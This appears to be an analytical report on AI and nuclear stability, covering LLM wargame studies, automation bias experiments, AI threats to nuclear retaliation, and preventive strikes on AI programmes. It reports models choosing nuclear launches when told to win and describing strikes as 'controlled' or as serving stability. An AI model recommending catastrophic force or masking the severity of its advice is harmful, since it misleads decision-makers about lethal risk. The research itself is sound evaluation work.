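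The other four models launched at least 79% of the time in both languages, whatever the situation. Switching away from English did not always reduce launches. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was already winning, it launched in 53% of English runs but in all French and Portuguese runs.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt and a winning position, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, it had launched in 40% of English runs, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate, even though that instruction had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

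Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to their victims. When winning, Claude Sonnet used moral language in 80% of its Japanese answers, compared with 43% of its English ones. In English, it launched in one of the 13 runs where it used such language and in 11 of the other 17. The moral language may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together. Another Claude model translated the prompts, which might have introduced differences, but translation cannot explain the result with the English prompt.

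### One model in three studies

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the main studies, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the test.

| Test | Outcome for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: advice in expert-written crises | Nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers |
| Payne: open-ended games | Reached the level of nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne: games with deadlines | Reached that level in 8 of 8 appearances |
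| Touchent: instructed to win, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the situation and language |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained roughly 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. Counting by game instead of by answer could make a rare choice look common, but it cannot by itself explain a figure of 95%. The goals and pressures in the games probably explain much of the rest.

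The evidence that AI models are inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that they are aggressive. How aggressive they appear depends heavily on the model and the test, and in most of the benchmark's crises the models did not recommend a nuclear option. Inconsistency appeared in all the main studies, although some of it may be reasonable. A good adviser might respond to a deadline, or give North Korea and the United States different advice, but it should not change its advice because someone has repeated the question or asked it to reason in another language.

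### Ways to reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) report that users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. One change lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. The others added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

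| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risk of an unwanted response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across the ten original games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

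Their results are too narrow to support that conclusion. They tested one model, played ten games for each change, and began every game in a neutral situation without a crisis. The score also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims. A model can avoid escalation by giving in to every demand, and in Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint helped its opponents win.

The experiment shows that small changes in a prompt can have large effects, which could make escalation more or less likely. Careful staff could add a request to consider de-escalation, and a hurried officer could remove it or stress the need to win. Lowering the temperature would make the model's answers more repeatable and reduce the risk that two officers receive opposite advice, but the advice could still be bad.

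### Answers missing from the list

Most of these tests make models choose from a fixed list, which might push them towards force if the list omits the answer they would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues checked this by rerunning a sample of their prompts with "None of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, and more often on the other subjects, especially arms control.

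Across all subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives. Most combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve. At least one of the two reviewers matched 28 of the 40 to the model's usual earlier answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The fixed list therefore seems to have made the models look slightly more forceful than they were, but not enough to overturn the main results.

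Free choice also has problems. League and Dawson found that in a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. In a nuclear crisis, a model that relied on the most similar historical case might confidently give advice that didn't fit the current one.

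### Comparing models with people

A model that escalates often might still be no worse than the officials it advises. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not include human players, so their studies cannot show how the models compare with people.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four exercises at American universities, giving the models the same briefings and options as the students. Three exercises concerned international tensions over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and the fourth concerned a wildfire. Instructors had graded each option by severity.

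In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what chance would produce. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17% to 33% of the time.

The models were not clearly more aggressive than the students, however. Both generally chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices were in the middle of the models' range. This differs from the Lamparth result, but the two studies used different models, scenarios and people. Neither shows how a president would act with nuclear missiles on the way. Even experienced players may take more risks in a game than in office, and League and Dawson note that wargames encourage people to act when real leaders might wait.

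The comparison with students also showed that a model's explanation can fail to reflect how severe its choice is. Solopova and colleagues found that all six models justified their actions mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, even as the actions became more severe. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described several nuclear strikes as "controlled". A reader who skimmed the reasons for a recommendation could easily miss how dangerous it was.

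### Newer models

None of these studies covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released later in 2026. Newer models may handle a crisis better, but greater general ability is not enough reason to expect that. In Touchent's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when the sides were level, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company and generation, launched in 93% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, launched less often than Sonnet in every situation.

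Jensen and colleagues warn that a system set up with a government's own instructions, documents and software may behave differently from the basic models they studied. A government would therefore have to test the exact version it planned to use.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that wargames can expose dangerous behaviour but cannot prove that a model is safe. If a model launches an attack in a game, its users learn that there is something to fix, but a model that never does so has been tested only in the crises its testers thought of, with the deadlines, goals and languages they chose.

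## Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

People who promise human control assume that someone will notice when AI advice is wrong. People sometimes follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Staff at a missile-warning centre could treat a false alarm as real, or miss an attack that the system failed to detect.

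More accurate software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied, probably because people stop looking for mistakes they rarely see. An officer who read ten assessments a day from a program that was right 99.9% of the time would encounter an error about once every 100 days.

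### An airliner, two warplanes and a cargo ship

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgement. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. In this case, more trust in the machine might have saved the passengers.

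During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. People also made mistakes, and standard practice was to rely on the automated settings by default. An operator could follow the Patriot without trusting it much, because overriding it would have meant departing from normal procedure.

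*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes a more recent case involving a chatbot. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials examined the underlying intelligence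 and stopped the operation.

The account relies on four anonymous sources, and boarding a ship is very different from using nuclear weapons. But the reported incident closely resembles the chain of events that Shanahan feared, in which an AI error passes from one document to another until nobody knows where it came from. Officials caught the mistake only after the military had begun to act on it. They were still in time because a cargo ship moves slowly and aircraft can turn back.

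### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

These cases show that both kinds of misjudgement happen, but not how often. To measure this, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

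Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds under time pressure:

1. They had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.
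3. They kept their first answer or changed it.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so about half of it was wrong. In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, out of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
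| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of easier rounds where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful because it covers only the rounds in which the AI could have misled someone. Its figures are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make a mistake by following the AI.

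Even these figures may overstate people's resistance to the AI. Participants counted as misled only if they gave up a correct answer, so anyone who was already wrong could not be counted. If people were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, civilians abandoned about 35% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and cadets about 11%. The civilians had some reason to defer, since their practice scores were barely better than guessing.

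Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing. These figures are based on a different set of switching rates, 11.6% overall for civilians and 6.5% for cadets, and the paper doesn't make clear which rounds they cover. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. Among the civilians, neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect.

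Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A commander would want that response, provided the description of the adviser is true. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, but the cadets followed it more. A manufacturer's exaggerated claims might have had the same effect.

The paper's figures on algorithm aversion are less informative. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But only about half the advice was correct, so people would have to have rejected roughly 90% of the correct advice. The 45% apparently includes everyone who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people distrust a machine that is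 right.

### Knowing a little about AI

The civilians came from the larger study by Horowitz and Kahn, which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

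Only 25 of the study's 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so it included very few experts. The finding is still a reason for caution about brief training courses, because a minister who has used a chatbot and heard one lecture on AI might be easier to mislead than one who has never used AI.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and 14% of those in the experiment answered both questions correctly. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education helped the cadets resist wrong advice but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives some reason for doubt, because once it controlled for whether people were cadets, neither their background in AI nor their trust in it significantly predicted whether they would follow wrong advice. The difference might come from how the academy selects students, from its general military training, or from the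 three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

### When the information is correct

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that a leader could catch every factual error and still make a worse decision because of AI. They begin with weaknesses in human judgement. People's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths may register as a statistic, an effect known as psychic numbing. People's attention is also limited, and in a crisis a vivid aim such as saving troops can draw it away from famine, climate effects and other remote consequences of nuclear war.

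Slovic and Lin think AI makes these weaknesses worse by producing warnings, images and interpretations faster than leaders can absorb them. Some of this material will be false, but accurate information can also mislead when it arrives without context. They imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving. A worried official then has to guess why, and may assume the worst.

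*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could choose to continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Among those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to the ground war. Support was almost as high, at 27.6%, among those told that it would kill 2 million.

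The researchers then let everyone choose between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. The smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people, seemed more acceptable when compared with one that would kill 2 million.

Kimball fears that AI that proposes options will leave good ones off a president's list, but the survey suggests that adding a terrible option can also do harm. A program that listed every feasible strike in order of size might make a medium-sized one look moderate, and a president who checked the list would find no mistakes in it.

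The survey did not involve AI, though, and its participants were members of the public with no real decision to make. Human planners can also present a very large strike alongside a smaller one. The survey therefore supports what Slovic and Lin say about human judgement much better than it supports their claim that AI will make that judgement worse.

The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, held a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-generated information. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports that participants trusted the AI when it supported their existing views and dismissed it when it didn't. Saltini's exercises had produced the same result. But AI sometimes helped by exposing hidden assumptions or leading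 a group to consider more alternatives.

This selective trust helps explain how people can rely on machines too much in one case and too little in another. The Vincennes crew expected an attack and rejected data that pointed to an airliner. A secret shipment of nuclear parts was presumably easy to believe in during a war with Iran. A president who already expects a nuclear attack may therefore be quick to accept a false alarm and slow to accept a correct report that nothing is coming.

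### From a cadet to a president

The cadet experiment is a poor guide to how a president would behave. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because relatively junior personnel do it, rather than senior White House officials. Participants could also compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas a president told that missiles are on the way has nothing comparable to check. The closest match is the harder rounds, which hid a key feature of the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out when they measured automation bias, because nobody could have verified the advice.

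A president would also normally hear the system's conclusion first, whereas every participant looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before receiving any advice, and so had an opinion of their own to defend. Because the advice was wrong about half the time, the experiment could not reproduce the complacency that may come from years of working with a reliable machine.

These differences suggest that a president would be more likely than a cadet to accept a wrong assessment. But a president also has advisers and a few minutes instead of seconds, and the stakes might make anyone more suspicious of a machine. The evidence can't settle which differences would matter more. Presidents are at least closer to the civilians than to the cadets in their preparation for the task, because they skip the regular nuclear exercises.

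The experiment is more informative about the officers on the warning teams, who are trained, work with sensor data, and can sometimes check a machine's conclusion against that data, as they did in 1979 and 1980. If three of them reviewed a wrong assessment, and each independently had an 8% chance of accepting it, all three would accept it only about once in 2,000 times. But the reviews offer much less protection if each officer relies on the previous one. The third officer knows that two colleagues have already approved the assessment and may check it less carefully. The workshop participants also thought that deference to senior people was widespread and could silence dissent.

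### Training and design

The best-supported measure is to make people check the machine's work themselves. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs prompt users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Adding a paragraph of reasons to a missile warning might therefore make a president more confident in it without making it easier to check.

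Every participant in the cadet experiment judged the data before seeing the AI's conclusion, so the experiment cannot show how much this order helps. Researchers could find out by showing half the participants the AI's conclusion first.

Some evidence also supports telling users how thoroughly a system has been tested. The cadets adjusted their trust to match what they were told, but the information had no significant effect on the young civilians. It would protect even the cadets only if someone independent of the developer had written the description.

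The evidence for training is promising but indirect. Cadets did better than civilians, but people were not randomly assigned to the training. A stronger test would randomly divide serving officers into two groups, train one, and compare how often each followed wrong advice. It should also include rounds in which the AI fails to flag something it should, because the cadet experiment did not measure errors of omission.

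There is less evidence that automatic warnings about bias work. In the last of the workshop's three rounds, AI flagged points where bias might affect the discussion, without recommending a decision. By then, each group had worked through the same crisis twice, so practice could account for any improvement. The Patriot shootdowns suggest another measure, no longer using the automated setting by default. That would reduce the pressure on operators to go along with the machine, but also slow their response to real missiles.

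Most of these measures would help the officers who prepare a warning more than the president, who has no time to check it. The officers would have to tell the president which conclusions came from AI and which of those nobody had been able to check.

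## Whether advanced AI could destroy a country's ability to retaliate

A country that expects its nuclear weapons to survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Suppose it has 300 warheads and expects 200 to survive. It could lose a third of its force by waiting, but it could still retaliate. If it comes to expect only three to survive, and thinks enemy defences could stop those, waiting could leave it unable to retaliate. It then has a reason to launch on warning, give commanders authority to fire, or let software do work that people used to do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation especially tempting.

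AI might cast doubt on a country's ability to retaliate by helping a rival find its nuclear weapons, disrupt the communications that control them, or shoot down the missiles fired in reply. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed these possibilities in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, but that efforts to escape it could be dangerous.

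### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a hypothetical system in which radar satellites detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Other satellites would use pulses of light to find submarines as deep as 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

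Most specialists doubt that advanced AI could destroy a country's ability to retaliate. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic sensors and AI. Only AI that processes passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, improved detection, and the gain was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Software cannot fully make up for a quieter submarine in a noisier ocean, because a program that reacts to fainter sounds also raises more false alarms. The submarine's owner can also use jamming and decoys to make detection harder.

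Geography also affects how easily submarines can be found. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay near home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe China's planned network of sensors, from the seabed to space, as a challenge to American submarines. Stefanick points out that a country can install sensors more easily off its own coast than off an enemy's, so the network might also help protect China's own submarines.

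On ChinaTalk, two former US officials disagreed about the danger. Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent enough to expose submarines. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and would not bet on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. McGuire doesn't identify a method that would find them, so Sanchez's review of the candidates is better evidence about known technology, though it is weaker evidence about sensors that nobody has invented. Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

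### Ten submarines

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 65%.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |
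| 99.9% | 1% |

A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. An attacker who was 99% sure of destroying each submarine would still face a one in ten chance that at least one would survive and retaliate.

The odds are worse for a country that keeps few submarines at sea. With two on patrol and a 90% chance of losing each, the chance that at least one survives is only 19%. Partly for this reason, Pimpale judges in a longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. Most submarines would be in port, and bombers and mobile missiles would be at known bases.

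A breakthrough could also make the assumption of independence false. Suppose a new sensor detects something that all ten submarines have in common, and so exposes either the whole fleet or none of it. If the attacker thinks the sensor has a 90% chance of working, each submarine still has a 90% chance of being destroyed. But the chance that any survive falls from 65% to 10%, which is the chance that the sensor fails and all ten survive.

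The attacker would therefore need to be almost certain that the sensor works. It could practise following one or two submarines but could not rehearse destroying the whole fleet, so the 90% would be partly a guess. A decoy that fooled the sensor once might also fool it repeatedly.

Some strategists would accept a first strike that left some enemy weapons intact. US policy has long included plans to limit damage by destroying enemy nuclear weapons, on the argument that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In peacetime, few leaders would choose to lose even two, but a leader who believed the enemy was about to strike anyway might accept much worse odds. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) notes that Cold War analysts considered a first strike launched in this belief the most likely path to all-out nuclear war.

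### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Existing AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and developers can train a program on pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing.

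Satellites are getting cheaper and more numerous. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that one company's 21 satellites could photograph a given place about six times a day, and that it planned to raise this to as many as 30. Thirty evenly spaced pictures a day would be 48 minutes apart, long enough for a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour to travel 32 kilometres. AI could find the truck in each picture faster, but closing the gaps between pictures would take more satellites or drones.

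An attacker that could track the truck constantly would still have to hit it. During a missile's half-hour flight, the truck could move 20 kilometres in any direction, so on open ground it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. The attacker might have to cover that area with nuclear explosions. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area. Vaddi suggests that conventional weapons already in the region could strike much sooner, though they would have to survive the enemy's air defences.

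The defender can also build decoys and cover roads with netting. It could attack the satellites during a war, although this would be highly provocative. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars greatly underestimate the difficulty of tracking mobile launchers because they assume countries will operate them badly. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that the ability to attack these forces was growing. Both could be right, because an attacker could find many more launchers than before and still miss some.

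### Attacking the command system

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate by breaking into the enemy's nuclear command system. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, and the hardest to assess. Replacing analogue equipment with digital makes the American system faster and more resilient, but Hays warns that it also creates new weaknesses. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find flaws in software, but thinks an attacker is more likely to delay or confuse a warning system than to take it over.

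Malware would have to stay hidden in the network until the attack. If the defender found it, the intrusion could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The attacker could not test the malware on the real system and would have to build a copy of that system from incomplete intelligence. The defender could meanwhile use AI to find and repair the flaws the malware was designed to exploit.

Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the research centre Perry World House, that even AGI would have no reliable way into computers isolated from outside networks. Such isolation is a strong obstacle, except to software corrupted before it is installed.

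Software also cannot reach some parts of the nuclear system. Certain command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either, since British submarines carry written instructions for that situation and Russia has Perimeter, a system designed to transmit launch orders if its leadership is destroyed.

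A short delay could still help an attacker. Pimpale estimates that submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If a cyberattack made officers doubt their screens for that long, the missiles might destroy the defender's silos before anyone ordered a launch, but the defender's submarines at sea would be unaffected.

### Shooting down the survivors

An attacker with good enough missile defences would not have to destroy every enemy weapon in its first strike. Current American defences fall far short of that. Pimpale's longer assessment gives the United States 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and, assuming misses were independent, would have only about a 63% chance of stopping them all.

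AI could improve predictions of a missile's path and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But a program would need data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy could alter its missile tests to mislead the program. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors.

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could reverse this cost advantage. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the arms race. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles cost the same as before, the side building interceptors would win, and it might then put tens of thousands of them in orbit. The argument is worth taking seriously because it relies mostly on technologies that engineers already understand.

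The numbers are less convincing, because the example requires costs to fall a hundredfold and Pimpale predicts a reduction of about tenfold in the same article. That would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, before counting misses and decoys. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where manufacturing and launch operations made up 31% to 51% of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper manufacturing and components, which Pimpale expects AI to deliver.

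A country facing a perfect missile shield could still use a nuclear torpedo or smuggle a weapon into a port. Glaser's article introduces studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Together, they suggest that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining".

### Whether AGI would be different

These studies mainly consider technologies that experts can already foresee, but AGI might invent others. Goldstein and Salib discuss a prediction by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligence would use new sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. They think this is possible but far from obvious. They believe the most common mistake people make is to underrate what AI could change, and the second most common is to imagine an AI that can do anything.

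A more specific worry is that AI could advance faster than rivals can respond. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build the satellites, interceptors and weapons for a disarming strike. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building. The lead would have to grow, which might happen if the best AI sped up its own development.

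Better analysis of existing intelligence could arrive much sooner. Winter-Levy notes that it would also be hard to detect, because rivals would see no new satellites or interceptors. If a program suddenly found most of China's mobile missiles in data the United States already had, China would have little reason to move them. Such analysis is a more plausible source of sudden danger than a vast construction project, but it would not find submarines the sensors had never picked up.

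Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If a missile crew chooses one of ten tunnels at random, even the cleverest enemy, with no other information, will guess correctly only one time in ten. Weisiger cites the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded brilliantly even though the attacking army could have been surrounded if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Opponents also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and nets against drones.

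In the tunnel example, an AI cannot predict a random choice, however intelligent it is, but a sensor that sees into the tunnel can detect the result. Weisiger concludes that no rational leader would attempt a disarming strike. That conclusion assumes that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, and McGuire doubts that this will remain true. The published evidence favours Weisiger for now.

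A leader would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with certainty where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. But Pimpale suggests that a state could, without attacking, reveal its new capabilities and demand that its rival give way.

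### Fear without a breakthrough

A threat to destroy a country's ability to retaliate could work even if the capability were exaggerated, because leaders cannot measure how many of their weapons would survive an attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a report in which RAND warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could substantially weaken a state's sense of security. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that people who expect to lose if they hesitate could have "itchier trigger fingers".

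Weisiger accepts that military AI could be destabilising if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Such claims would be hard to disprove, because rivals can see little evidence of an improvement in intelligence analysis. A government might hear that an enemy's AI had located its missiles and have no way to check.

China already cites American missile defence as one reason for changing its nuclear forces. Arms Control Today reports that China, in its 2025 white paper, accuses the United States of blurring the line between defence and offence, and says it is improving its own early warning, rapid response and ability to survive an attack. The complaint may be partly an excuse for an expansion that China wanted anyway. If it is sincere, China is reacting to what American defences may become, since the 44 interceptors the United States now has could not stop a large attack.

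### What a fearful state might do

The simplest response is to build more warheads. If an enemy could destroy 99% of a country's warheads, a country with 300 would have three left, while one with 1,500 would have 15. But the enemy might see the expansion as preparation for an attack and build more weapons itself. If Pimpale is right about costs, the enemy might also be able to counter each new missile for less than the missile cost.

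**Hiding weapons better** can be cheap, but it has risks. Missile trucks that drive faster are more likely to have accidents. Forces that send fewer radio messages are harder to find, but they may be harder to reach with an order to stand down. If a country moves its launchers out of their bases during a crisis, the enemy may conclude that it is about to fire them.

*The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that a crisis becomes less stable when countries expand and disperse their forces or lower the threshold for launch. This is too sweeping, because a country whose weapons are already well hidden when a crisis begins has less reason to fire early, so its enemy has less reason to fear a sudden launch.

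A policy of launch on warning, which means firing missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them, would risk starting a war over a false alarm. If the enemy's missiles could arrive in ten minutes, officers would have almost no time to check a warning with a second kind of sensor, and leaders might turn to software to judge whether the attack is real.

A country that feared an attack on its leaders could delegate authority to launch nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib imagine the United States doing this if AI-guided drones made it easier to assassinate the president. Killing the president would then no longer prevent retaliation, but more people could start a war by mistake or without permission. If ten commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of doing so, the total risk would be about 1% a year.

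Goldstein and Salib also describe a dead hand that, unlike Perimeter, would launch unless someone sent it a coded signal at regular intervals. In such a system, a broken transmitter could start a nuclear war.

A country needs years to build submarines or new missiles, but its leaders can delegate authority or order a switch to launch on warning within days. If a rival's AI seemed to be advancing quickly, the faster measures, which are also the most dangerous, might be the only ones available in time.

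## Whether a rival's apparent AI breakthrough would provoke an attack

A country that feared for its nuclear forces could protect them, but it could also attack the rival's AI programme before that programme produced anything dangerous. Such an attack would be preventive, based on a guess about what the AI would be able to do.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND analyst Karl Mueller describes how a country might attack a rival's AI programme. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build them, and the attacker might use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. Mueller writes that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a country military and cyber power that nobody can resist, defences against a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth,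 and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. A government that believed even half of this might conclude that it would lose its independence if a rival got AGI first.

In 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that the United States should consider extreme measures if a surprise breakthrough put China close to reaching AGI first. These included strikes on Chinese data centres before China got there. Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop an AGI project.

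### A promise nobody can enforce

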